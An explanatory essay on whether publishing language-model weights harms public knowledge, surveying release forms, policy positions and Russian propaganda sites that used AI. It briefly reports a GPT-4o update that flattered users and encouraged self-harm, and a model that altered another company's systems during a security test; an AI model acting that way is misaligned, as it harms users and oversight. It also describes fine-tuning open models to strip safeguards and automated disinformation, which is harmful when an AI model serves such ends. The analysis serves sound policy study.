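# Open-weight release of language models and the risk to public knowledge and debate

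## What open-weight release is and how it could harm public knowledge

Open-weight release is the publication of a trained language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it and change it. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China release models this way, and Amazon and OpenAI in the United States do so with some of theirs. Other models, including Anthropic's Claude, are closed, which means people can use them only through the developer's or a partner company's servers.

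Much of the dispute over open-weight release concerns cyberattacks, biological weapons and competition with China, but the practice could also harm public knowledge. People use language models to look things up, write and argue, and a developer who has published a model's weights cannot monitor how others use the model or take it back. This benefits propagandists as well as people who do not want a few companies to decide which questions get answered.

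### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A language model writes by predicting text one fragment at a time, and its weights are the numbers that determine each prediction. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights across trillions of fragments of text until the predictions improve. Training takes a great deal of money and hardware, but copying the finished weights only requires downloading them.

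Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. Someone collects examples of the behaviour they want, say a few thousand questions with answers in a certain tone, and trains the model on them for a little longer, which adjusts its weights. Developers fine-tune their own models to make them helpful and to make them refuse some requests. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, for any purpose, and Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal. Responsibility for an open model can therefore fall on the developer who trains it, the host who distributes its weights (usually the website Hugging Face) and the modifier who alters and republishes it.

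An open-weight model is one whose weights are widely available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts such a model as open even if the developer keeps the training data and code private and the licence forbids certain uses. For a model to be "open source", the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open software, also requires the developer to supply the code and a recipe for the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe. Some models are fully open, however. Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, publishes training data as well as weights, and a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

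The difference matters to anyone who wants to check a model's answers. Suppose a historian suspects that a model's description of a war is slanted. If the model is fully open, the historian can search the training data for the cause. With only the weights, the historian can test the model's answers and examine its inner workings, but can only infer what the training data contained.

### Five properties of open weights

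Kapoor and colleagues listed five properties that set open-weight models apart from closed ones: more people can access them, users can customise them more easily, users can run them locally, developers cannot recall them after release, and developers cannot monitor how they are used.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 illustrates how publishing a model's weights can broaden access to it. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. If K3 had been a closed model, would-be customers would have had no way to use it. But Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days, after which other organisations could host the model themselves. They would still need the hardware, and Kapoor and colleagues count expertise and the cost of computing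 among the barriers that remain after publication.

Open weights also make models easier to customise. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had to use the methods that OpenAI provided. Anyone can rework Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, without the company's permission, and modifiers have built more than 170,000 variants of it, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's figures. Many modifiers just compress a model to fit on smaller machines, or adapt it to a language or a trade. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. Customers of hosted fine-tuning services can also weaken the safeguards of closed models, so the difference is partly one of degree.

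Local use means the model runs on the user's own machine. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and find out what is wrong with it, even without mobile coverage, because the model runs on the phone. A closed assistant would need a connection and would send the picture to a company's server. A hospital can use an open model on patient records, and a newspaper can use one on leaked documents, without showing them to a third party.

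A comparison of two OpenAI models by Casper and colleagues shows that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for users of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. If that model had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask hosts to remove the old one, but every copy already downloaded would still work.

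Monitoring fails for a similar reason. If someone writes five hundred fake reviews with ChatGPT, the requests go to OpenAI's servers, where the company can notice the pattern and close the account. OpenAI can't see those requests if the person runs gpt-oss-120b on a private computer instead. Some monitoring may still be possible, because many people rent open models from cloud companies rather than running them at home. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange it with companies that specialise in hosting open models, which at least know which models they are running.

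### Open models in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the strongest American one is Amazon's Ergo, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which puts Kimi about three months behind the best closed models. The lead changes quickly; Xiaomi held it in September, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'*. Chinese developers also lead in use. Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Hugging Face, a site that had 13 million users in 2025 and now hosts more than three million public models, reported in March 2026 that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads. Download counts are a poor guide to influence, because automated systems inflate them and most downloads go to very small models. Among models of known size,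 those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese report on another Hugging Face survey. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, provides better evidence that people use large open models, although it handles only a small part of all use. Mozilla found that open models held eight of the top ten places on OpenRouter by volume of text in August 2026, and that Chinese developers had built seven of the eight.

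### Release forms between closed and open

Developers have more than two options. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a spectrum that runs from a company's internal use to the release of weights, data and code without restriction. The boundary that matters most on it is the point where the weights become public. Short of that point a developer can still update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. The main forms are these:

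- Hosted access: the public uses the model through a website or a programming interface, and the weights stay on the developer's servers.
- Hosted fine-tuning: customers train their own variant on those servers and never receive the weights.
- Researcher-only access: the developer lets approved researchers study the model more closely than ordinary customers can.
- Gated download: the developer gives the weights only to people who identify themselves or whom it approves.
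- Download under an acceptable-use policy: anyone can take the weights, on licence terms that forbid certain uses.
- Staged release: the developer widens access in steps and decides at each one whether to continue, wait or stop.

A delay alone does not make a release staged. On 23 October 2026, Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released them on schedule. Twelve days of hosted use might have revealed a problem, but the company had already announced the date.

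### Epistemic harm and its five forms

Epistemic harm here means damage to a society's shared means of finding out what is true and debating it. It occurs when newspapers, courts, reference works and public meetings get worse at catching false stories, not merely when one person believes one. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes local threats to how individuals reason from global threats to collective knowledge. It also describes how local threats become global when enough people accept lower standards for believing something, which leaves the knowledge they share less well justified.

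Democratic government, science and markets all depend on some common ground about facts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that many uses of AI may together destroy this common ground, even though no single use does. If that is right, release decisions are hard to judge, because each release can look harmless on its own and the total harm can't be attributed to one developer.

Some harms to public knowledge are as likely with a closed model as with an open one. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the core harm arises when a person receives a fluent, finished answer and never judges it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that people may lose their skills of judgement if they rely on badly aligned models. Publishing the weights is more likely to affect five other harms. It may worsen four of them, which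 are mass-produced deception, the persuasion of individuals, slanted answers and the loss of any means to tell who wrote a text. It may lessen the fifth, the control of knowledge by a few providers.

The most familiar harm is mass-produced deception. For example, a town council might ask residents whether to close a library and receive four hundred letters, most of which one person generated in an afternoon. The council would then have a false picture of what the town thinks, and the real letters would count for less. When an organised group uses deception like this, usually in secret, to change what a public believes or how it acts, this is called an influence operation. Open weights help such a group because the model's developer can't detect what the group is doing and cut off its access.

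In persuasion of individuals, a model converses with one person at a time and responds to what they say. For example, a father who is unsure about vaccinating his daughter might spend an evening with a friendly chatbot built to talk him out of it. With a closed model, the refusals its developer trained into it may hinder the chatbot's builder, but with an open one the builder can try to train them out and then fine-tune the model to be more convincing. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it survives such deliberate changes to the weights.

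Open-weight release could also spread slanted or censored answers. For example, a pupil might ask a homework assistant about a protest that the government crushed and get a summary that omits the deaths. Closed models can give such answers too, but publishing the weights lets a developer's slant pass into products that other companies build on the model, whose users may never learn which model lies underneath. Someone can also modify the model to add a new slant and republish it. But publication also lets outsiders test the model as much as they like and retrain it, so it could either increase or reduce this harm.

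When people cannot tell who or what wrote a text, harm can follow even if the text is true. For example, a newspaper editor might receive a moving letter from a nurse about conditions at the local hospital and be unable to tell whether the nurse exists. Printing the letter may deceive readers, but rejecting all such letters would deprive real nurses of a way to be heard. One proposed remedy is the watermark, a hidden statistical or behavioural signal that identifies a model's text or the model itself. The developer of a closed model can add a watermark to text on its own servers. Someone who runs an open model can skip that step, so a watermark for open models has to be built into the weights and survive tampering.

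Open release might reduce the harm of a few providers controlling knowledge. If a school, a newsroom and a town hall all use the same closed assistant, and the company decides that it will no longer discuss a disputed election, all three get the same refusal. Kapoor and colleagues argue that closed developers decide alone what counts as acceptable behaviour, whereas people who build on open models can decide otherwise for their own users. Using a variety of models may also keep one model's errors from appearing everywhere at once. Some communities have no provider to depend on. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds its own speech models for te reo Māori, a language with "no commercial market to speak of".

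Open-weight models are less varied than one might expect from their number. 华尔街见闻 reports that 1.5% of the model repositories on Hugging Face receive 99.2% of the downloads. Qwen's 170,000 variants all derive from one company's work, and a gap in what Qwen learned will remain in any variant whose maker did not look for it. Releasing the weights gives people a way to depart from the developer's choices, but many will never use it.

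The harms and benefits of a release depend on what people could do without it. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. Whoever flooded the council with letters might otherwise have used a closed service, an older open model or a few paid writers, so only the added harm counts against the new release. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Benefits should be measured the same way. A new open model does little to free anyone from a dominant provider if an equally good open model was already available to download.

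## Four views on whether open release and public knowledge conflict

Even the companies that signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter defending open models, accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. People disagree about whether this makes a society worse at finding out what is true. Some think it does and want to limit open release. Others think open release protects public knowledge. A third group thinks it makes little difference because propagandists rarely lack text, and a fourth would test each model and use the results to decide who gets access. These views overlap, and some of their best-known advocates concede points that support an opposing view.

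### The case for limiting open release

The version of this case that deals most directly with public debate is by Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*. David Evan Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and used to work at Meta. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, make a broader case that also covers weapons and cyberattacks, as do Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

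1. People who want to deceive the public at scale can use a language model to write the material, tailor it to each reader and choose the targets.
2. The developer of a closed model can hinder them by training the model to refuse, capping each customer's output, watching for abuse and closing accounts.
3. Publishing the weights removes these obstacles for good.
4. Social networks, newspapers and readers cannot yet catch most of what would get through.
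5. Developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways.

They conclude that developers should keep the weights of their most capable models private until there is good evidence that release would be safe.

Harris gives nine reasons why someone with bad intentions would prefer an open model, and most of them bear on public debate. A closed service can limit how much each customer generates, but someone running an open model on their own hardware is limited only by that hardware, which is perhaps enough to hold a different conversation with every voter on a list. They can also have the model search public posts, or a stolen database, for people who are easy to anger or mislead. An open model can also reword text from other models to remove their watermarks.

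GPT-4chan illustrates how little anyone can do after an open release. Its maker trained an open model from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, to write hate speech in the style of the web forum 4chan. Hugging Face eventually took the model down, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and Harris found that it was still freely available elsewhere.

Few groups could build such a tool from scratch. Harris put the cost of training a new, highly capable model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out most of the criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and smaller intelligence agencies that might want one. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Canadian members of parliament that once a developer has spent over $100 million training a model, others can cheaply make it very good at one particular task, especially if it is open.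 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists disinformation as one reason people might do this.

Advocates of open release often reply that publishing software makes it safer, because more people look for faults. Seger and colleagues think the comparison fails for language models. A programmer who finds a bug in a web browser can usually write a patch, and most users will install it. Faults in a model take longer to study and often have no simple fix, and a propagandist who benefits from a fault has a reason to keep the old version.

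Seger and colleagues defend a fairly narrow limit. They expect some highly capable models to be too risky to publish at first, but think these may become safe to publish once society is better prepared. In 2023 they thought that existing models had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. Özcan and colleagues would leave existing models alone but withhold any future model that nobody can release safely. Harris went further and proposed a pause on all new open releases. One condition for ending it was that removing a model's safety features should not be much cheaper than training a similar model from scratch. He also suggested treating any model with more than ten billion parameters as higher-risk, a threshold that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b exceeds more than tenfold.

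Nobody seriously disputes that publishing a model's weights removes the developer's controls, so the argument rests mainly on the claim that those controls hold propagandists back. If refusals and account bans prevent a lot of deception, losing them adds a lot of risk. But if a propagandist can get the same text by disguising a request to a closed model, or from an older open model, open release adds little risk. Harris explains how the controls disappear but does not estimate how much deception they prevent.

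He also accepts that most harms need a channel, such as a social network, to reach people. He therefore proposes that platforms label AI-generated content and limit the reach of accounts that may not belong to a human. These measures would work against text from any model, so the better they work, the less there is to gain from restricting open models.

### The case that open release protects public knowledge

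*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI assistant's help to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her plans go to an American company's servers, where a rogue employee or a spy could steal them. Her government could also ask the company to hand them over. Running an open model on her own laptop would keep the plans on that machine.

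Alex Gladstein is chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, which has given AI assistants to dozens of activists. He makes the same argument for journalists who need to keep their reporting secret and for groups planning election monitoring. He adds that closed services generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people. These reporters and monitors are few, but public knowledge depends heavily on what they find out.

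Other advocates worry more about who controls the models that ordinary people use. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that if people come to get most of their information through AI assistants, a society will need many different assistants for the same reason it needs many newspapers. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) goes further, arguing that restrictions would leave the most powerful technology only to groups rich enough to train their own models or unscrupulous enough to steal them, and that these groups could come to dominate everyone else. The title refers to the fear that centralising AI in the name of safety would reverse the gains of the Enlightenment.

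Civil liberties groups have taken a similar line. An article from the ACLU of Oklahoma credits openness with many advantages for democracy, and Giandana Gigena (2026), in *Openness in AI development*, describes projects in which openness can give people more say over AI. The argument that these advocates share can be put in four premises:

1. People can investigate the powerful only if they can ask questions without a company or a government watching.
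2. A society should be able to examine the models that it relies on for information.
3. If a few companies run all the good models, those companies, and any government that can put pressure on them, control what everyone can ask.
4. Only downloadable weights guarantee privacy, outside inspection and a choice of provider, because nobody can withdraw them later.

They conclude that developers should be free to publish weights, and that governments should deal with misuse in other ways than by restricting release.

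The word "only" in the fourth premise matters most. Seger and colleagues agree that inspection and shared control are valuable, but they think developers and governments can secure much of both by giving researchers and auditors special access and giving the public a say in major decisions. They may be largely right about inspection. A few hundred researchers with deep access to a closed model could find a political slant in its answers and, if the developer allowed it, publish their findings. Releasing only the weights also leaves the training data hidden, and Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* calls for fully open models instead.

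Private use is harder to replace. A company can promise to delete a dissident's questions, but she has to trust the promise, and a court can order the company to keep them. But the benefit of an open model depends on what she can run. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to power the personal agents that activists need, and the strongest open models require far more hardware than a laptop has. An activist who rents a server to run one has to trust the server's owner. She is still better off than with a closed service, since she can choose a host in another country or switch hosts, but she loses the complete privacy of Gladstein's example.

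If nobody can see what the dissident asks her model or take it away from her, the same is true of someone preparing a smear campaign against her. *America Should Out-Open China*, from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, compares open AI to strong encryption and argues that lawful technologies should be able to exist without a point at which the government can take control. It grants that they will necessarily empower criminals as well as dissidents. Someone who holds this view can agree with Harris about what open weights make possible and still reject his conclusion, because they value freedom from control more.

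Critics doubt that open weights spread power as widely as advocates hope. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, deny that open weights are a cure-all for democratisation or accountability. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that open models have not really disrupted the dominant companies, and that some developers talk of "democratization" to win exemptions from regulation.

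But concern about concentrated power extends beyond opponents of regulation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper and now works at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent concentrated power. Her view is compatible with the paper, which listed decentralised control as a benefit of openness and proposed withholding only some models.

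The July letter supports this case less than its title and many signatories might suggest. The signatories argue mainly on economic grounds that open models cost less, increase competition and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They ask the US government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. Two of their points bear on public knowledge: closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The only specific misuse they discuss is cyberattack, where they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They do not mention disinformation, and it is not obvious what the equivalent of such a model would be for a newspaper reader or a voter.

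### The case that release changes little

In early 2023, Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model on request, and within about a week someone leaked the weights. Many experts expected a surge of scams and disinformation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, questioned this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that slightly weaker models had been available to download for years, and that they knew of no documented malicious use apart from a research study. Kapoor returned to the question of marginal risk in the 2024 survey.

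Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the malicious use was going unreported, because plenty of other misuse was being reported. Students were cheating on homework, bots were flooding a science-fiction magazine with stories, and the news site CNET had published financial advice full of errors. The people responsible wanted to save time or make money and did not need an open model. OpenAI can train ChatGPT to refuse to write misinformation, but it cannot stop students from using it to write essays. Much of the careless, machine-written text that clutters public debate would therefore exist even if every model were closed.

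To explain why malicious use was so rare, they took up a suggestion by the philosopher Seth Lazar, that the cost of producing lies is not what limits influence operations. The full argument has four premises:

1. To change what people believe, a campaign must write its message, get it in front of them and convince them.
2. Writing was already cheap, and the other two steps are the hard ones.
3. A language model mainly makes the writing cheaper.
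4. A propagandist who cannot use one model can use another or pay a human writer.

If all four hold, publishing one more model adds little, and disinformation is a weak reason to withhold it.

Suppose a campaign spends $10,000 of its $100,000 budget on writers and the rest on fake accounts, advertising and staff who build up a following. A free model that writes perfectly would save at most a tenth of the budget. If the campaign is failing because nobody follows its accounts, better writing might not help at all. More polished prose could even hurt email scammers, whose difficulty is finding victims. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a paper arguing that scammers make their messages less convincing on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

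Others have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that more misinformation matters little when most people have limited appetite for it. Participants in a discussion reported by the Atlantic Council (2024) recalled a crudely altered video from 2020 that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi appear drunk. It spread widely without the use of AI, perhaps because such material is more useful for reinforcing what an audience already believes than for changing minds. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, notes that misinformation has been a problem since the printing press.

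The argument depends most on the claim that models do little more than make writing cheaper. According to Stanford Law School, the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily said that to be worth fearing, synthetic media would have to be uniquely persuasive or reach audiences that other media cannot. Language models might do either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves thought that the biggest threat from language models was probably personalised conversation, which can persuade people much better than a single untargeted message. A model can hold thousands of such conversations at a time, far more than the few a human propagandist can manage.

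Models may also help reach people. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment called CounterCloud, in which an automated system found political articles, wrote rebuttals, invented journalists to sign them and posted on Twitter to draw readers to them. The system therefore did some of the distribution, which accounts for most of the money in the budget above. But an automated post still has to find an audience, and this kind of experiment cannot establish that real readers would believe it.

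Reaching people may also be easier locally than nationally. The Atlantic Council's participants expected national media to quickly debunk a fake video of a presidential candidate, but thought deception could be more dangerous at the local level, where American newspapers are in severe financial trouble. A town with no reporter may have nobody to check whether four hundred letters about the library came from residents.

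Narayanan and Kapoor took no position on whether developers should publish weights, and said they might be wrong about the risk. They proposed that people rethink the danger if no reports of malicious use had appeared some months after the leak. They made this proposal in 2023, when models were much weaker. Their argument also covers only deliberate deception, not how release affects slanted answers or a few companies' control over knowledge.

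### The case for letting tests decide

The last view rejects a single answer for all models. The AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman set out an early version of the spectrum of release forms in 2023, and if access comes in degrees, a developer can match the degree to the danger. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a related position in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought to ban open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. For the rest, he wanted mandatory tests. The reasoning can be reduced to three premises:

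1. The danger of a release depends on what the model can do, including after other people modify it, and on who gets access.
2. Developers or outside testers can measure that danger before release.
3. Governments can make every developer of a sufficiently capable model take the tests and act on the results.

It follows that open and closed models should face the same tests, and that access should depend on how they perform.

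OpenAI did something like this with its open-weight models in 2025. It delayed the release, fine-tuned a model to carry out malicious tasks, and tested the result. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones and published the weights. Testing a deliberately corrupted version answers the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because others will remove its safeguards. But in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that OpenAI used its own framework with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. The three researchers write that each new open model is an "uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless there are shared standards.

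The US government has a voluntary safety review for AI models, but it apparently excludes open ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a trade group called the Little Tech Association. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks this should not exempt it from the same scrutiny. To enforce the tests, he would ban hosts and cloud companies from supplying any model that failed.

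For public knowledge, the most important premise is that tests can measure the danger, but the tests Amodei proposes leave out manipulation, propaganda and disinformation. They cover "cyber, biological, and alignment risks", where alignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. A model could pass all three kinds of test and still be very good at persuading a worried father not to vaccinate his daughter, especially if someone had fine-tuned it to do so. MacCarthy's suggestions for cooperation with China are similarly limited to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Amodei was writing about his most serious national security concerns, so he may well think that manipulation matters too. But under the tests he describes, a model's ability to manipulate people would not affect whether its developer could publish it.

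Someone could add a test for persuasion, but it would be harder to design than a cybersecurity test, in which the model either breaks into the target system or fails. To test persuasion, researchers need human volunteers and a way to tell whether a change of mind would last outside the experiment. Testing one model at a time would also miss harm that builds up from many small uses.

Tests will sometimes be inconclusive, and the people who favour them disagree about what to do then. Harris accepts tiers of risk but expects the developer to show that a model is safe to release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* favours openness by default even for the most capable models, arguing that precaution leaves everyone dependent on a few companies. Amodei wants testing, rather than assumptions made in advance, to settle whether open models pose a greater risk.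 He also rejects the letter's assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years. It is unclear whether deception has a similar imbalance, because inventing a rumour usually takes less time than checking it, but fact-checkers can use models too.

### Who signed the July letter, and who stands to gain

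Microsoft led the work on the letter, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The first version, dated 24 July 2026, had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Palantir, the French developer Mistral, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which have both long promoted open software. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 companies by 2 August, and a later version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists about 270, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

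Many of the signatories would profit from more open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that a company's position tends to follow from how it makes money. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains from every additional model people use. On the Monday after the letter, it launched an alliance to promote open models as a tool for cyber defence. Gladstein reports that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face. The many start-ups on the list can build their products more cheaply with open models.

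Anthropic and OpenAI, on the other hand, sell access to closed models, and free alternatives could force down their prices. Both were preparing to offer shares to the public at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2023 that companies with proprietary models obviously stand to benefit from unsupported claims about misuse. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. He also agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

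OpenAI's signature fits the pattern less well. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that a week before the letter, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, called open release a risk that makes AI "ungovernable". Ball added that he might accept the marginal risk of publishing a model as capable as Kimi K3. OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter commits no company to publish anything. Still, the list of signatories is hard to reconcile with Gladstein's charge that the top American AI companies oppose open weights. Most of them have endorsed the idea, and the one conspicuous exception says it opposes a ban.

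The commercial dispute also has little to do with public knowledge. The letter and Anthropic's reply cover competition, cyberattacks, biological weapons and rivalry with China, but not how open models affect elections, news or reference works.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of the disagreement is about values. People who agree on every fact might still differ over how much deception a society should tolerate for the sake of private inquiry. But much of it turns on seven questions of fact:

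- What have open models added to real propaganda campaigns? If campaigns have reached more people or changed more minds with their help, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is in trouble. If campaigns have only produced more text that nobody reads, Harris's is.
- How persuasive can someone make an open model by modifying it, and does anyone test for this before release? A model that changes minds in conversation would overcome one of the obstacles that are supposed to make release harmless.
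- Do open models spread censorship, bias and planted falsehoods, or do they help outsiders to find and correct them? Having many providers does little for public knowledge if most of them build on the same slanted model.
- Do safeguards and labels for AI-generated content survive once anyone can change the weights? If they did, developers could publish models without giving up all control, and the case for limiting release would lose much of its force.
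- Can staged, gated or researcher-only access deliver the benefits of openness? Seger and colleagues think that it can deliver many of them, while Gladstein's dissident needs a model that nobody can watch or withdraw.
- Can licence terms, legal duties and liability influence people who download a model and alter it? A propagandist abroad may ignore a licence, but a company that hosts models has an address and assets.
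- Does restraint by one developer or country change what people can obtain? Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, warns that the United States will cede the field to China if it does not develop safer open models of its own. If an equally capable model appears elsewhere within weeks, withholding one does little to prevent deception.

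## What open models have added to propaganda campaigns

At least one large propaganda network, the Russian operation CopyCop, very probably writes its articles with open-weight models. It set up about 300 fake websites between January and September 2025, most of them posing as news outlets. Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no such case in 2023, when they wrote about the LLaMA leak. It is harder to show that open weights made CopyCop more harmful, because its forerunner worked well with a closed model and the false stories that spread furthest seem to have been created by people.

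### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues break the analysis of marginal risk into six steps. Applied to propaganda, they look like this:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. A military intelligence service with hundreds of websites poses a different threat from one person writing fake reviews.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Around the 2016 US election, 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Researchers still debate what effect this had.
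3. List the existing defences. Social networks remove fake accounts, journalists expose fake outlets, and the developers of closed models ban users.
4. Look for evidence that open models add harm beyond what human writers or a closed model with imperfect safeguards would allow.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. A social network that looks for accounts acting in concert, for instance, can catch them whoever or whatever wrote their posts.
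6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast open models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues found six of the seven misuse studies in their survey incomplete by these steps, but they stress that an incomplete study may still be correct about what it covers. The method does not compare a release's benefits with its harms, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

The fourth step is the hardest for propaganda because researchers rarely see the same campaign with and without a language model, though they did in one case.

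### A Russian news site before and after it adopted AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and a professional web design. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. The operators planted each false story among many real articles to make it look like ordinary journalism. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

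Most of the site was filler. At first the operators copied articles word for word, largely from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. On 20 September 2023 they began using a language model to rewrite articles instead, mostly ones from Fox News and Russian state media. One article published that day carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leftover notes show that the operators asked for a cynical tone towards the American government and had the model score articles for importance.

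Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used this abrupt switch as a natural experiment. They had copied the site's archive before the exposure and compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier months before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

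They also tried to measure whether the site covered more subjects. They used a topic model, a program that groups words into topics (28 in this case) and estimates what share of each article belongs to each topic. For every article they then calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article about a single topic has an entropy of zero, and one that mixes several has a higher value. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Strictly, this means that a typical article mixed more topics. A site could cover many more subjects, one per article, without raising its average at all. The change in sources is better evidence of breadth. Because the model could translate and add a slant, the operators were no longer limited to outlets that already wrote in the tone they wanted. Coverage of guns and crime increased too, even after Wack and colleagues allowed for the wars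 in Ukraine and Israel, though they could not tell whether the operators intended this.

Finally, they tested whether the switch had reduced the articles' quality. They showed American adults articles about the invasion of Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it, and included 880 participants in the analysis. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily have been chance, and participants found the site equally credible in both periods. The articles produced with GPT-3 therefore roughly matched the partisan articles the site used to copy, even though the site was publishing more than twice as much.

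The researchers asked people to read the articles and measured their agreement immediately afterwards. The experiment could not show how many Americans came across DC Weekly on their own, or whether any of them still believed its claims a week later. Wack and colleagues also could not rule out that the operators made other changes when they adopted AI.

GPT-3 was a closed model, which is the most important detail for the dispute over open weights. OpenAI could in principle have noticed the site's requests and cut off its access, but the site kept up its higher output through the ten weeks the data cover.

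### CopyCop's self-hosted models

Similar sites soon appeared. The Clemson researchers linked newly registered web addresses to DC Weekly, according to the cybersecurity company Recorded Future (2024), which named the network CopyCop. In a second report, Recorded Future (2024) counted 120 new sites that June, with more than 1,000 profiles of invented journalists.

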